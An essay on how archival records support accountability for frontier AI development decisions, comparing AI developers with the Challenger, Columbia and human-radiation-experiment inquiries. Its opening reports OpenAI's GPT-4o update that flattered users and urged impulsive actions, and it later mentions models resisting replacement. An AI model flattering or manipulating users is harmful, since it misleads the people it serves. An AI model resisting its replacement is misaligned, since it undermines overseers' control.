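# Keeping a record of frontier AI development decisions for later accountability

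## What is an archival record, and what does accountability need from it?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their staff decide what data a model learns from, which dangers to test it for and when to release it. Years later, a court, regulator, commission, journalist or historian may need to reconstruct those decisions. They might first ask who knew that a model had failed a safety test before its release, and what those people did about it. Whether they can find out depends on what people wrote down at the time, what the company kept, and who may read it. Archivists have worked on such problems since the nineteenth century.

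In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had generally looked good, but some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. The model had not failed any release test, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against these results, launched the update, and later called that decision a mistake.

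The account is candid, but its key sentence is "we decided to launch the model", and OpenAI does not name the people who decided. Nor does it say which testers had doubts, whom they told, who had the authority to delay the launch or whether anyone argued for a delay. OpenAI also published the post on 2 May, when it already knew how the launch had turned out. The post is good evidence of what the company told the public that day, but it is less reliable on what staff thought on 24 April.

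### The archivists' terms

A record is a document or data file that people or systems make in the course of work and that someone keeps as evidence of that work. The Society of American Archivists defines it more loosely, as stored information that serves "as an extension of human memory or to support accountability". Its dictionary also reprints the definition in US federal law, which covers both what an agency has preserved and what is "appropriate for preservation". A memo can therefore count as a federal record even if an official threw it away. The federal definition applies to government agencies, and any record-keeping duties AI developers have come from other laws.

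At a developer, the results sheet from a safety evaluation is a record, and so is a tester's message that the model seems wrong. A bare score of 0.82 in a database hardly qualifies, because a reader can't tell which model got it, on which test or on what day. McGovern and Samuels, whom the dictionary quotes, wrote in 1997 that data become records once their content, context and structure are kept together.

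Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, distinguish between records from a system, such as logs of what it did, and records about it, such as notes on how people designed and approved it. Software can produce logs automatically, but somebody usually has to write down the reasons for a choice. In their survey of 100 practitioners, 87% said their organisation recorded some information automatically and 47% said it recorded some by hand. The manual records respondents mentioned most often concerned system design and updates. The respondents came from many industries, so the figures are weak evidence about frontier developers in particular.

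Provenance is the history of a record: who made it, in what work, and through whose hands it has passed. InterPARES Trust's *provenance* entry puts the weight on the relationship between records and the people or organisations that created, kept and used them. Take a table of failed tests. In the folder that a launch committee worked from, it suggests that the committee could have seen the failures. On one engineer's laptop, the identical table shows only that the engineer could. (Machine-learning researchers often use "data provenance" more narrowly, for the origin of a training dataset.)

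Appraisal means deciding which records are worth keeping permanently, and whoever decides has some use in mind. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, commits to keeping the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly within the company. It will also interview each model about its development and use, and keep the responses with a report. Claude Opus 3, which the company retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through a full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic gives four reasons for the policy, and accountability is not among them: the safety risks of models that resist replacement, the harm to users attached to a model, research on past models, and the possible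 welfare of the models themselves. The commitment does not cover the messages and memos in which staff decided to release a model.

A retention schedule sets how long an organisation keeps each kind of record before destroying it. OpenAI normally keeps user content for 30 days, according to The Decoder. Proposed periods for development records are much longer. *AI System Documentation* (2024), by NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, cites a law firm that suggests three years after a system goes out of use and a group of music-industry bodies that suggests at least seven. NTIA agreed that developers should keep documentation for some years after deployment ends, but did not specify how many.

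A legal hold suspends routine deletion because someone expects a lawsuit or an inquiry. In 2025 a US court imposed one on OpenAI in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. OpenAI had to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to save new logs as of 26 September 2025 but required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already saved. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the Times still wanted user data from April to September 2025. Those months include the days of the sycophantic update, so the hold may have saved some of the conversations by accident. The order covered output logs and did not require OpenAI to keep the messages in which staff discussed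 the launch.

The custodian is the body that holds records and controls access to them. Anthropic is the custodian of its old weights and OpenAI of its logs, so each company controls access to records it made. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights for at least the lifetime of the company, but it has made no firm commitment for after a bankruptcy or merger, when an investigator may need them most. An independent archive avoids this dependence on the company by taking over the records, a step that Case Western Reserve University's *Glossary of Archival Terminology* calls accessioning.

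### Why archivists keep the makers' order

Archivists keep all the records from one office, company or family together instead of sorting them by subject, as librarians do with books. Natalis de Wailly set out this rule, known as *respect des fonds*, in an 1841 circular to French archives. The Society of American Archivists' entry on *respect des fonds* describes how the rule spread to Prussia and the Netherlands, where Dutch archivists also preserved the internal arrangement of the files. The entry quotes Michel Duchein, who argued in 1983 that an archival document has a reason to exist only as part of a whole.

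The GPT-4o launch shows how rearranging records could lose evidence. Suppose OpenAI answered an inquiry by handing over every message that contained the word "sycophancy", sorted by date. By OpenAI's own account, the hands-on testing never explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some testers worried about tone and style and some felt that the behaviour was off. The search could miss all of their messages. It would also separate each message it found from its thread, so nobody could see who had received it or what they replied. It would hide gaps in the original files as well. If the folder that the approvers used held the favourable user trial but no testers' notes, the absence of those notes would be evidence of what the approvers had in front of them.

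Digital work makes the principle harder to apply. One launch discussion may be spread across a chat channel, a shared document, an issue tracker and a code repository, which leaves no single original order. Some archivists would keep an original order only where it is usable. A developer can still record which thread each reply belongs to, which version of a document people had at the time, and who had access to it. An investigator can also search a copy by subject without disturbing the original arrangement, which was much harder with paper.

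### Where the consequential choices fall

A developer's choices fall into roughly six stages, and each stage leaves its own kinds of record. Two of these kinds, checkpoints and transcripts, are unique to AI. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. A transcript is the stored log of one AI run, with its prompts, outputs, written reasoning and actions.

| Stage | What the developer decides | Typical records |
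|---|---|---|
| Data | Which sources to use and what to filter out | Source lists, licences, filtering code, instructions to annotators |
| Training | Which behaviour to reward, when to stop or restart | Configuration files, run logs, checkpoints |
| Evaluation | What to test and what counts as failure | Test sets, scores, transcripts, testers' notes |
| Internal use | Which staff and AI agents may use the model, with what permissions | Access grants, transcripts, monitoring alerts |
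| Release | Whether to launch, delay or restrict | Risk assessments, approvals, objections, published safety reports |
| Response to incidents | Whether to patch or withdraw, and whom to tell | Alerts, message threads, change logs, reviews |

In practice the stages overlap. OpenAI's GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. An investigator who had only the tests of the individual changes might find nothing wrong. A record of who approved the combination and what they checked afterwards would be more useful.

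Records that are sufficient to rebuild a model also don't necessarily show who made which decisions. One company that NTIA cites wanted developers to keep the dataset, architecture, settings, training schedule and random seed so that a model could be retrained. An engineer with all of these could in principle reproduce GPT-4o without learning who added the user ratings or why. The music-industry bodies asked for more, including the names of those responsible and the decisions they made during development.

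### Three purposes

The *Universal Declaration on Archives*, which the International Council on Archives adopted in 2010 and UNESCO endorsed a year later, lists accountability, understanding the past and guiding future action among the uses of archives. But assigning responsibility, writing history and learning from failure require different records and conflicting rules on access.

Responsibility is accountability in the strict sense. Chappidi and colleagues, and Brandes in *Record Sufficiency* (2026), work from a model by the political scientist Mark Bovens. In this model, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, with possible consequences for the actor. A forum such as a court needs names, times and powers to establish who received the test result, who could have stopped the release and what each of them did next. *Who Can Say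 No?* (2026) calls for much the same records from companies that act on a model's output. The court also needs the legal power to demand the records, since the actor may have reason to withhold them. It needs them while it can still act, but it does not have to publish them.

Learning from a failure requires a lot of technical detail but few names. For GPT-4o, the relevant records would be the weighting of the reward signals, the data from the user trial and transcripts of the bad conversations. They would be most useful if engineers, including those at other developers, received them within weeks, with users' identities removed. Staff who expect their notes to become evidence against them may write less, or write defensively. Chappidi and colleagues found a related kind of resistance. Of their 100 respondents, 23 said that employees had tried to push back against record-keeping or evade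 it, and one described people changing data en masse to meet targets and changing it back after the audit. Yet 58 agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the changes were positive. These are self-reports about record-keeping in general, so they don't show how engineers at a frontier developer would behave under the threat of a lawsuit.

Historians want material that neither a court nor an engineer would think to request. For example, OpenAI wrote that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice "wasn't a primary focus" before the incident. To test that statement, a historian would need planning documents, rejected proposals, usage studies and ordinary correspondence, much of which will have looked unimportant to the people who wrote it. Historians can wait for access, so an embargo (a fixed period during which a preserved record stays closed)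 could protect employees and trade secrets for decades with little harm to historical research. The same delay would ruin a court case. But if a developer destroyed its launch correspondence after three years, it might do little harm to engineers, more to courts, and the most to historians.

### Four tests

Whatever the purpose, an investigator can ask whether a body of records is complete and authentic, whether people can understand it without help from its makers, and whether investigators can get access to it.

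A record is complete enough if it holds what a reader needs to answer the question, including the parts that embarrass its maker, even if other material is lost. Brandes observes that organisations usually keep the inputs to a decision and its outcome, but less often the step in between: which rule someone applied, on what authority and within what limits. OpenAI's post has the same gap. Brandes also cites Zhao and colleagues, who showed that a record written only by the audited party cannot prove that nothing is missing, even if nobody has tampered with what is there. It helps if someone else also holds a copy, as an outside testing group does when it keeps its own report.

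A record is authentic if it really comes from the person and date it states and nobody has altered it since. The international standard for digital archives, ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025), likewise ties authenticity to knowing a record's provenance and being sure it is unchanged. An authentic memo can still contain a lie. Brandes made 164 defective variants of three synthetic decision records. A basic format check caught every variant that lacked a required section but none of the others, and a record with false contents passed even the more demanding checks. To expose a lie, an investigator needs evidence from outside the record, ideally a second record by someone the decision-maker does not control.

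The third test also comes from the digital-archive standard. As the Digital Preservation Coalition explains, the standard's intended readers must be able to use preserved information without scarce resources, "including named individuals". A dozen employees might understand a note that reads "v7b under the bar on persuasion, shipping with mitigation" when it was written. Ten years later, a judge would need to know what v7b was, what the bar was and what the mitigation did, and those employees may have left the company or be unwilling to talk. Software also becomes obsolete, and a checkpoint is of little use without code that can load it.

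To use a record, an investigator must know that it exists, find out who holds it, have the right to read it and have the means to open it. Preserving a record well does not guarantee any of these. ISO points out that the word "open" in the standard's name, Open Archival Information System, does not imply unrestricted access. Anthropic, for example, has committed to keeping its old model weights and says it is exploring public access to select retired models, but the commitment gives an outside investigator no right to examine any of them.

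## What have NASA's records let investigators reconstruct?

Investigators of the space shuttle Challenger disaster had access that outsiders to AI developers lack. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven of its crew. A presidential commission under William Rogers questioned witnesses under oath and collected documents from NASA, the US space agency, and its contractors. When the commission finished that June, it gave its records to the National Archives, which keeps them permanently and lets anyone read them. Later writers have used them to recheck the commission's explanation, and one rejected much of it.

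Most of the argument is about the evening before the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch in the cold. By midnight the company's managers had sent NASA a signed recommendation to go ahead.

### The evening of 27 January 1986

Thiokol built each booster from segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary back-up. On some earlier flights, hot gas had eaten into the rings (erosion) or got past the primary ring before it sealed (blow-by). Gas that got past both rings could burn through the side of the rocket.

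The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually known as the Rogers Commission, gives the fullest account of the evening. NASA had called off that day's launch because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. At about 2:30 p.m., Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager in Utah, called the seal engineers together to discuss the forecast. He then phoned Allan McDonald, who represented Thiokol at Kennedy Space Center in Florida, and McDonald asked NASA for a conference call. Investigators know this mainly from what the two men remembered.

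A first call at 5:45 p.m. shows how weak such evidence can be. Thiokol explained its concerns, without charts, to managers from Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in Alabama that ran the booster project. Judson Lovingood of Marshall told the Commission that he had heard a recommendation to delay, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, had heard only questions that needed looking into. Neither man could point to a document from the call that would settle the disagreement.

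The main conference began at 8:45 p.m. and linked 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. The evidence for this conference is much better because Thiokol faxed its charts to both NASA centres. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal engineer, argued that cold hardens the rubber and thickens the grease, so the primary ring takes longer to move into place. For roughly the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, the secondary ring can stop any gas that gets past the primary ring. After that, the joint opens under pressure and the secondary ring may lose contact with the metal. A slow primary ring could therefore still be unsealed when the secondary ring was no longer a reliable back-up.

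Boisjoly's best evidence came from a launch in January 1985, when the rings were at an estimated 53°F (12°C). He had inspected the hardware afterwards and found jet-black grease between the rings, along arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, then presented a chart recommending that NASA wait until the rings reached 53°F. Thiokol expected them to be about 29°F (−2°C) the next morning. Because that chart was on file, nobody could plausibly deny that Thiokol had first advised delay.

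NASA argued its side aloud, so the record of it comes from testimony. Someone pointed out that a flight in October 1985 had also had blow-by, with its rings at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly answered that the soot from the colder flight was much worse, but when NASA asked him to quantify the effect of cold, he said he couldn't. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. According to press reports, Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Mulloy agreed that he might have used some of those words but could not remember when. He believed that only people in the room in Florida had heard them, in which case the remark could not have put pressure on the managers in Utah.

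At about 10:30 p.m. Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice-president in charge of the boosters, asked for five minutes off the line. The Utah group muted its phone and talked for half an hour. The Commission's account of this caucus relies on what people said about it weeks later, apart from the handwritten notes that Kilminster read out afterwards. Boisjoly testified that he and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting, Thompson with a sketch and Boisjoly with photographs of the soot, until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four executives made the decision without the engineers.

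Lund did not dispute the remark about the hats. He explained that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening it had ended up trying to prove that the motor would fail. The witnesses disagree more about the mood that evening and people's motives. Lund and Mason remembered a calm discussion of engineering. Mason stressed tests in which a ring had still sealed with an eighth of an inch cut out of it. In his account on the Online Ethics Center's site, Boisjoly says Mason asked in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly.

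At 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. McDonald refused to sign it, so Kilminster signed it in Utah and faxed it. McDonald's notes, which the Commission printed with its hearings, record that the fax arrived at 11:27 p.m., but the Commission's chronology lists it as sent at 11:45.

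The fax recommended launching on 28 January and set no minimum temperature. At about 5 a.m. Mulloy and Reinartz told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol's concern had been resolved, and Lucas saw the fax. When the Commission asked why he had not warned anyone higher up, he cited the signed fax. Four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The fax recorded the decision and the name of the man responsible, but not the names of the engineers who had objected. An AI developer that filed a launch approval without the dissents would leave the same gap.

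### How the disagreement came out

In a closed session on 10 February, Sally Ride, an astronaut and member of the Commission, asked whether NASA had any internal memos about launching with cold O-rings. She had read in the *New York Times* about memos on erosion. Mulloy described the teleconference. He said that Thiokol had wanted to point out that the launch would be outside its experience, and that everyone had concluded there was no problem. He left out the recommendation not to launch. McDonald, who was in the room, asked to speak and told the Commission about it. He added that he had with him the faxed charts from the first presentation and from after the caucus.

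Four days later the Commission asked Mulloy whether NASA taped such calls, and he said that was not its practice. The commissioners then asked for everybody's notes to see whether, in Eugene Covert's words, they "all attended the same meeting". McDonald wrote his 14 pages of notes after the event and put "(I think)" beside several names. In a signed addition, he explains that he had since found in a suit pocket a slip of paper he had written as Thiokol gave its final recommendation.

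A tape would have settled at least one question that the notes could not. Just before the caucus, McDonald made a remark about the secondary ring that Hardy and Mulloy took as support for launching, since that ring would be in position to seal if gas got past the primary ring. In McDonald's notes, the same remark is a warning that cold slows both rings, that the effect on the primary is much worse, and that Thiokol should consider this in choosing a minimum temperature. The two accounts agree on the technical point about the secondary ring but differ on what McDonald concluded from it.

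Much of this evidence survived by luck. Thiokol put its argument on charts and faxed them partly because the participants were too far apart to meet. Hardy asked for a written recommendation, and McDonald kept his copies and chose to speak. Reporters also found two engineers who described the debate but, fearing for their jobs, refused to be recorded or named. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2006), one of them was a key participant whom the Commission had not yet contacted.

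The Commission put witnesses under oath. According to *Voyage Into History* (Harwood, 1986), it asked NASA to keep people involved in the launch decision off its internal investigating teams. It also checked testimony against files. Mulloy testified that concern about the O-rings was in the readiness record up to the final review before launch, but the Commission went through several inches of readiness papers for the flight and found no mention of it.

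The Challenger commission kept the material it gathered. The National Archives' *Records of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* lists 148 boxes of reports, photographs and other submissions, with transcripts of 62 hearings and 172 staff interviews. The commission's staff numbered the submissions in order of arrival and indexed them by date and subject. The index makes them easy to search, but the numbers do not show where a memo sat in NASA's own files.

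### Broken rules or accepted risk?

According to the Commission, senior officials made a flawed decision because their subordinates did not pass on what they knew. It found that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and that Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers to accommodate a major customer. The Commission also criticised NASA's use of waivers. Since December 1982, NASA had classed the O-rings as a part with no back-up whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985 it placed a formal constraint on further launches because of them, and Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row.

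The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996) argues for a different explanation from the Commission's, which she had at first accepted. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she recalls spending a year on about 5,000 pages of hearing transcripts and the technical appendices, expecting to find that managers had broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. About halfway through, she decided she had made "a tremendous mistake". She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that she read an exchange between a commissioner and a NASA manager at the National Archives and concluded that the Commission had not understood the language NASA's people were using.

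At NASA, for example, a "waiver" was the prescribed way to fly with a known departure from a requirement, and it came with a written technical rationale and signatures. To an outsider, the word sounds like a way round a rule. To show why such rationales had satisfied competent people, Vaughan needed papers from years before the accident. She used the Commission's documents and interviews, its five-volume report, a separate report by a House of Representatives committee, and her own interviews. SuperSummary, a study-guide site, puts the NASA records at 122,000 pages, which is probably the size of the whole archive and more than she read closely.

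The papers from earlier flight-readiness reviews were among the most useful. At these reviews, contractors and then successively senior NASA managers certified each shuttle as fit to fly. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found 0.053 inches of erosion on one ring and blamed a fault in the putty that protected it. In 1984 they found soot behind a primary ring and calculated that such leaks would stop by themselves. Later damage counted as acceptable if it fell "within the experience base", and each safe return seemed to support that judgement. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, described to the Commission how the readiness papers gave less detail about erosion as a result. The paper for a flight in April 1984 gave figures for the erosion, and one from early 1985 referred to those figures. After that, the papers reported only that erosion had happened again and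 was not of concern. The booster project did not class erosion as an anomaly, so it sent no anomaly reports about it to higher management.

Any one of these papers might seem reasonable on its own. Vaughan saw the standard shift, a process she called the normalisation of deviance, only by reading several years of them in sequence. She says in *Theorizing disaster* that her own mistakes led her to find mistakes in the documentary record. The Commission had the same papers and had noticed that Marshall's managers believed they had an ample safety margin, but it was mainly trying to explain one launch, and a few days of records explained much of it.

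The two explanations are partly compatible. Vaughan's is the better account of why managers had come to tolerate erosion by January 1986, but it does less to excuse what they did the night before the launch. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy phoned Aldrich to say that bad weather might stop ships recovering parts of the boosters, and he did not mention the O-rings. He told the Commission that the O-ring matter had been resolved at his own level and broke no launch rule. This supports both Vaughan's point that people were following procedure and the Commission's complaint that the procedure let them keep quiet.

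Boisjoly's and McDonald's statements are harder to reconcile with a shared acceptance of the risk. In a July 1985 memo, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly warned his superiors that without immediate action Thiokol risked losing a flight and the launch pad with it. The night before the launch, McDonald told NASA's managers that he would not want to explain it to a board of inquiry. Both men thought that NASA had reversed the burden of proof, and Brian Russell, another Thiokol manager on the call, says the same in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Hardy thought the discussion was much like others before a flight. But Boisjoly also testified in 1986 that the bench tests had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions. By that account, he too had accepted some of the risk, but not the added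 risk from the cold.

### Testing a later claim against the charts

Edward Tufte, who writes on the display of data, blamed the engineers' charts. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he argued that the engineers had the right theory but never showed it. None of their 13 charts related temperature to damage across all the flights. The charts gave temperatures for only two flights, leaving out 92% of the temperature data, and omitted the many launches without damage. Tufte plotted damage against temperature in one graph, which shows damage rising as the temperature falls, and wrote that no one would have dared to launch with such a graph.

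Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly himself, went back to the charts and found that Tufte had plotted two flights by O-ring temperature and the others by air temperature, all on one axis. Any reader can check this against the engineers' temperature table, which has a column for each. The rings warm up and cool down more slowly than the air, so the two temperatures can differ. For the two flights in question, the table lists 64°F for the air and 53°F for the rings in January 1985, and 78°F and 75°F in October 1985. If Tufte had used air temperature throughout, the flight with his highest damage score would have moved from 53°F to 64°F, and the trend would have looked much less striking.

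Their second objection is that the engineers did not have the data for Tufte's graph. In September 1985 Boisjoly listed information that might explain the damage, including the air temperature at each launch, and according to Robison and colleagues he received none of it. This matters more than the muddled axis because it answers the charge of incompetence, but it is also harder to verify. A surviving list can show that Boisjoly asked, while the claim that nobody answered depends partly on his own account, given in defense of his conduct. The same article reports that the engineers privately believed no shuttle should fly until the fault was found and fixed, a stronger position than the one Boisjoly described under oath in 1986.

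Part of Tufte's criticism is still valid. Robison and colleagues concede that the engineers could have presented their case better, and the charts leave out the flights without damage. But no document can show whether a better graph would have stopped the launch.

### Columbia's emails and Apollo's tapes

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds into the launch of the shuttle Columbia, a piece of insulating foam struck its left wing. Engineers could not tell from the launch film how bad the damage was, so some of them wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, identified three requests for images, none of which succeeded. Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer, made one of them by email on 21 January. The next day Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, stopped the inquiries to the Defense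 Department. Rocha then wrote a much angrier email calling the refusal wrong. He printed it and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it because he did not want to bypass his superiors. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

The Board could follow parts of this dispute more closely than the Rogers Commission had followed the Thiokol caucus. Emails record their time, sender and recipients, and these were written by people who did not yet know how the flight would end. The unsent draft also records an objection that the formal minutes could not have contained. But some of the requests were made by phone or in person, and the Board needed interviews to connect them. The Board also drew on the Challenger archive through Vaughan, who joined as a researcher and wrote a chapter of its report.

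Both inquiries relied on charts, faxes and emails that people had to write because their readers were elsewhere, and on the ordinary paperwork of earlier flights, which showed what people had become used to. Neither inquiry depended on a single official account of the decision. In 1986 the nearest thing to one, Kilminster's fax, had misled the people who relied on it.

If Challenger had landed safely, much of the evidence might have disappeared. NASA would have had its readiness papers, which did not mention the O-rings, and perhaps the fax. It had no tape of the call. McDonald would have had little reason to write 14 pages of notes, and nobody would have questioned the people in the caucus. An inquiry can preserve papers and create testimony, but it usually starts after a disaster, so near misses leave a thinner record.

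NASA has had a history office since 1959, and its centres collect papers and interview former staff. In a later account held in the collection at Johnson Space Center in Houston, Aldrich cites his memo of 14 January 1986 about the delays to the previous shuttle flight and rejects the idea that the press goaded NASA into launching. Such collections add to an agency's working files, but the staff who keep them do not necessarily control what happens to those files.

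In July 1969, ground stations in Australia and California recorded the signal from Apollo 11, the first Moon landing, on telemetry tapes. The recordings included television pictures sharper than those the public saw. The tapes were a backup in case the live broadcast failed, which it did not. Decades later, NASA staff tried to find them by searching storage records and questioning retired colleagues. In 2009 they concluded that NASA had probably erased and reused the tapes during a tape shortage. Broadcast copies survived, some at television companies, and NASA had those restored instead.

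## What happened to the records of secret nuclear programs?

Investigators had a fair idea which NASA records to ask for because NASA did most of its work in public, but the agencies that developed America's nuclear weapons did much of theirs in secret. In 1994 a presidential committee set out to learn how often they and other agencies had experimented on people with radiation. Nobody could tell it how many experiments there had been, who had sponsored them or where the files were.

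In the 1940s, doctors with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, injected unsuspecting hospital patients with plutonium to learn how to protect weapons workers. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, took over the project in 1947, and the Department of Energy later inherited the files of both. In late 1993 the Albuquerque Tribune named several of the patients, and Hazel O'Leary, the Secretary of Energy, promised to open the records. The scandal led President Clinton to appoint a committee of inquiry on 15 January 1994.

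### Searching for the experiments

According to its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, a group of fourteen private citizens, had to uncover the history of the government's radiation experiments on people from 1944 to 1974. It also had to examine cases in which the government had deliberately released radiation into the environment, propose ethical standards for judging the experiments and releases, and recommend ways to prevent any repetition. President Clinton told every agency involved to give the committee any relevant document, secret or not.

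At first the agencies were supposed to find the documents and send them to the Committee. According to the sources volume of the Committee's *Final Report*, this plan soon failed because nobody remembered enough about the old programmes to know what to look for. The Committee's staff and the agencies then searched together. An agency's old papers might be in the National Archives, in a federal records centre or still in its own offices. Somebody might also have destroyed them, lost them or taken them home.

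The records centres are warehouses where agencies store records but keep legal control of them. No archivist arranges or describes the boxes, so the main guide to their contents is the form the agency filled in when it shipped them. Some forms describe a whole shipment in a sentence or two, and the forms for a single group of records can run to tens of thousands of pages.

Attempts to protect secrets made the disorder worse. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, officials spent years moving classified papers from their original files into one collection of about 300 cubic feet, with no order by date, subject or source. The Committee's staff searched it with a classified electronic index. Oak Ridge also sent more than 2,500 cubic feet of files to the National Archives in Atlanta, but first removed everything still classified because Atlanta had nowhere to store secret papers. A historian in Atlanta may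 therefore think an office's file is complete when the papers its officials considered most sensitive are missing. Archivists adopted *respect des fonds* to avoid this kind of damage.

The Committee's staff found some records by luck. For a while it seemed that nobody had taken verbatim minutes at meetings of the AEC's outside medical advisers. Then the staff came across a few in the AEC's files on fallout, and a few more in 1995 at the Energy Department's History Division.

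By October 1995 the Committee had identified nearly 4,000 experiments, but the count depends on what qualifies as an experiment. According to the Department of Defense's *Results of DOD Human Radiation Experiment Records Search*, an official told military organisations to "err on the side of inclusion". Many of the records they reported concerned projects that had used radiation only for diagnosis or evaluation.

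For most of the 4,000 experiments, the Committee found only fragments, typically without the subjects' names or doses. It concluded that most had used small tracer doses, similar to those in research today, but the gaps in the records make that conclusion less certain. Because it could not assess the experiments one by one, it chose eight categories for case studies. It wanted to include groups that researchers might have exploited, but research reports from 40 years earlier rarely noted a subject's class or ethnicity, so children were the only such group it could readily identify.

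### What had disappeared

*The Records of Our Past*, part of the Committee's final report, describes the losses agency by agency. The CIA could find no records of its part in secret military panels that had discussed human experiments. The Defense Department had apparently lost or destroyed most of the records of the Naval Radiological Defense Laboratory. The health department could confirm that it had done classified research for the military, but not what the research was or how much it had done.

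The Committee stressed that all these losses happened before it was created and assumed that most resulted from routine disposal. Nobody can check this properly, because the agencies often lost or destroyed their lists of destroyed documents too.

The files of the AEC's Division of Intelligence probably held information on the deliberate releases of radiation. Notes to the Committee's online *ACHRE Report* describe how the files were destroyed in three purges. The first began shortly after the AEC abolished the division in 1971. The second followed the creation of the Energy Department in 1977, when staff short of storage space destroyed most of what was left. In 1988 the department began to require an inventory of every document classified as Secret, and many offices destroyed their Secret documents to avoid the work, which may have destroyed the last fragments of the division's files. The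 third purge is relevant to record-keeping rules for AI developers because a duty to list records can encourage people to destroy them, unless a ban on destroying them comes first.

Even preserved records were not always usable. From 1949 to 1979, the Smithsonian Institution collected summaries of government-sponsored research in progress, and these still exist on microfiche. Their indexes are on magnetic tapes formatted for 1970s mainframe computers. The Smithsonian's technicians could not read the tapes, so the Committee's staff left the collection unexamined.

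The Committee found that the government had not routinely created the records needed to account for secret programmes later, and had not adequately kept those it did create. According to *Openness in Government*, part of the Clinton administration's reply, the Committee recommended that agencies:

- entrust their most important historical collections to the National Archives;
- publish their indexes and folder lists, after declassifying them where necessary;
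- keep complete public records of the documents they destroy;
- review public access to records held by private contractors and by institutions with federal funding.

The administration accepted most of this but refused to keep every notice of destruction, saying that agencies routinely dispose of too many records. Clinton instead directed agencies to permanently keep any records of classified experiments on people. This protects records already known to be sensitive, but it does not help an investigator who finds other records missing and needs to know whether they were discarded routinely or to hide something. The number of records is also a weaker objection for a software company, which can log its deletions automatically.

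The Committee took better care of its own papers. Its records schedule with the National Archives makes its requests to the agencies and their responses permanent records, so a later reader can see where it looked as well as what it found.

### Secrecy against lawsuits

On 17 April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wrote to a Dr Fidler, who handled declassification at Oak Ridge. Haywood wanted to withhold any document that mentioned research on human subjects if its release could turn the public against the AEC or lead to "legal suits". He asked Fidler to reclassify three such documents from "restricted" to "secret" and to check whether any copies had already gone to outsiders. The Energy Department declassified the memorandum in February 1994, and Valtin (2012) reprints it in *U.S. AEC document*.

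Haywood did not mention any enemy or weapon. Yet officials said for decades that they had kept such tests secret only to protect national security, according to Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994).

Other papers confirm that the wording of Haywood's memo was deliberate. In *The AEC's Reaction*, the Committee follows one report on two of the plutonium patients. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the Manhattan Project's deputy medical director, judged that the existing rules allowed its release. Two months later a declassification officer disagreed. The officer thought the doctors had probably obtained consent, but noted that the report did not mention it and that without the right papers the government was open to "a devastating lawsuit". In July two directors at Argonne National Laboratory also thought that release would not harm the national interest. The AEC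 still refused, because the injections had not been a treatment. The report thus stayed secret even though people inside the programme had considered the security question and seen no obstacle to release.

In the same year, the AEC adopted stricter rules for research on patients. Its general manager, Carroll Wilson, required some prospect of benefit to the patient and written evidence of consent. The AEC would declassify only experiments that met both conditions, and the 17 plutonium injections that came before the rules met neither. The rules meant to protect patients therefore also became a reason to keep those injections secret. A fuller report on the injections, written in 1950, became the basis for widely used plutonium safety procedures, but the public could not get it until 1971.

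The AEC also had its insurance and public relations staff review medical papers before release, at least until April 1949. In 1948 the Insurance Branch worried that one paper "might arouse some claim consciousness on the part of former employees".

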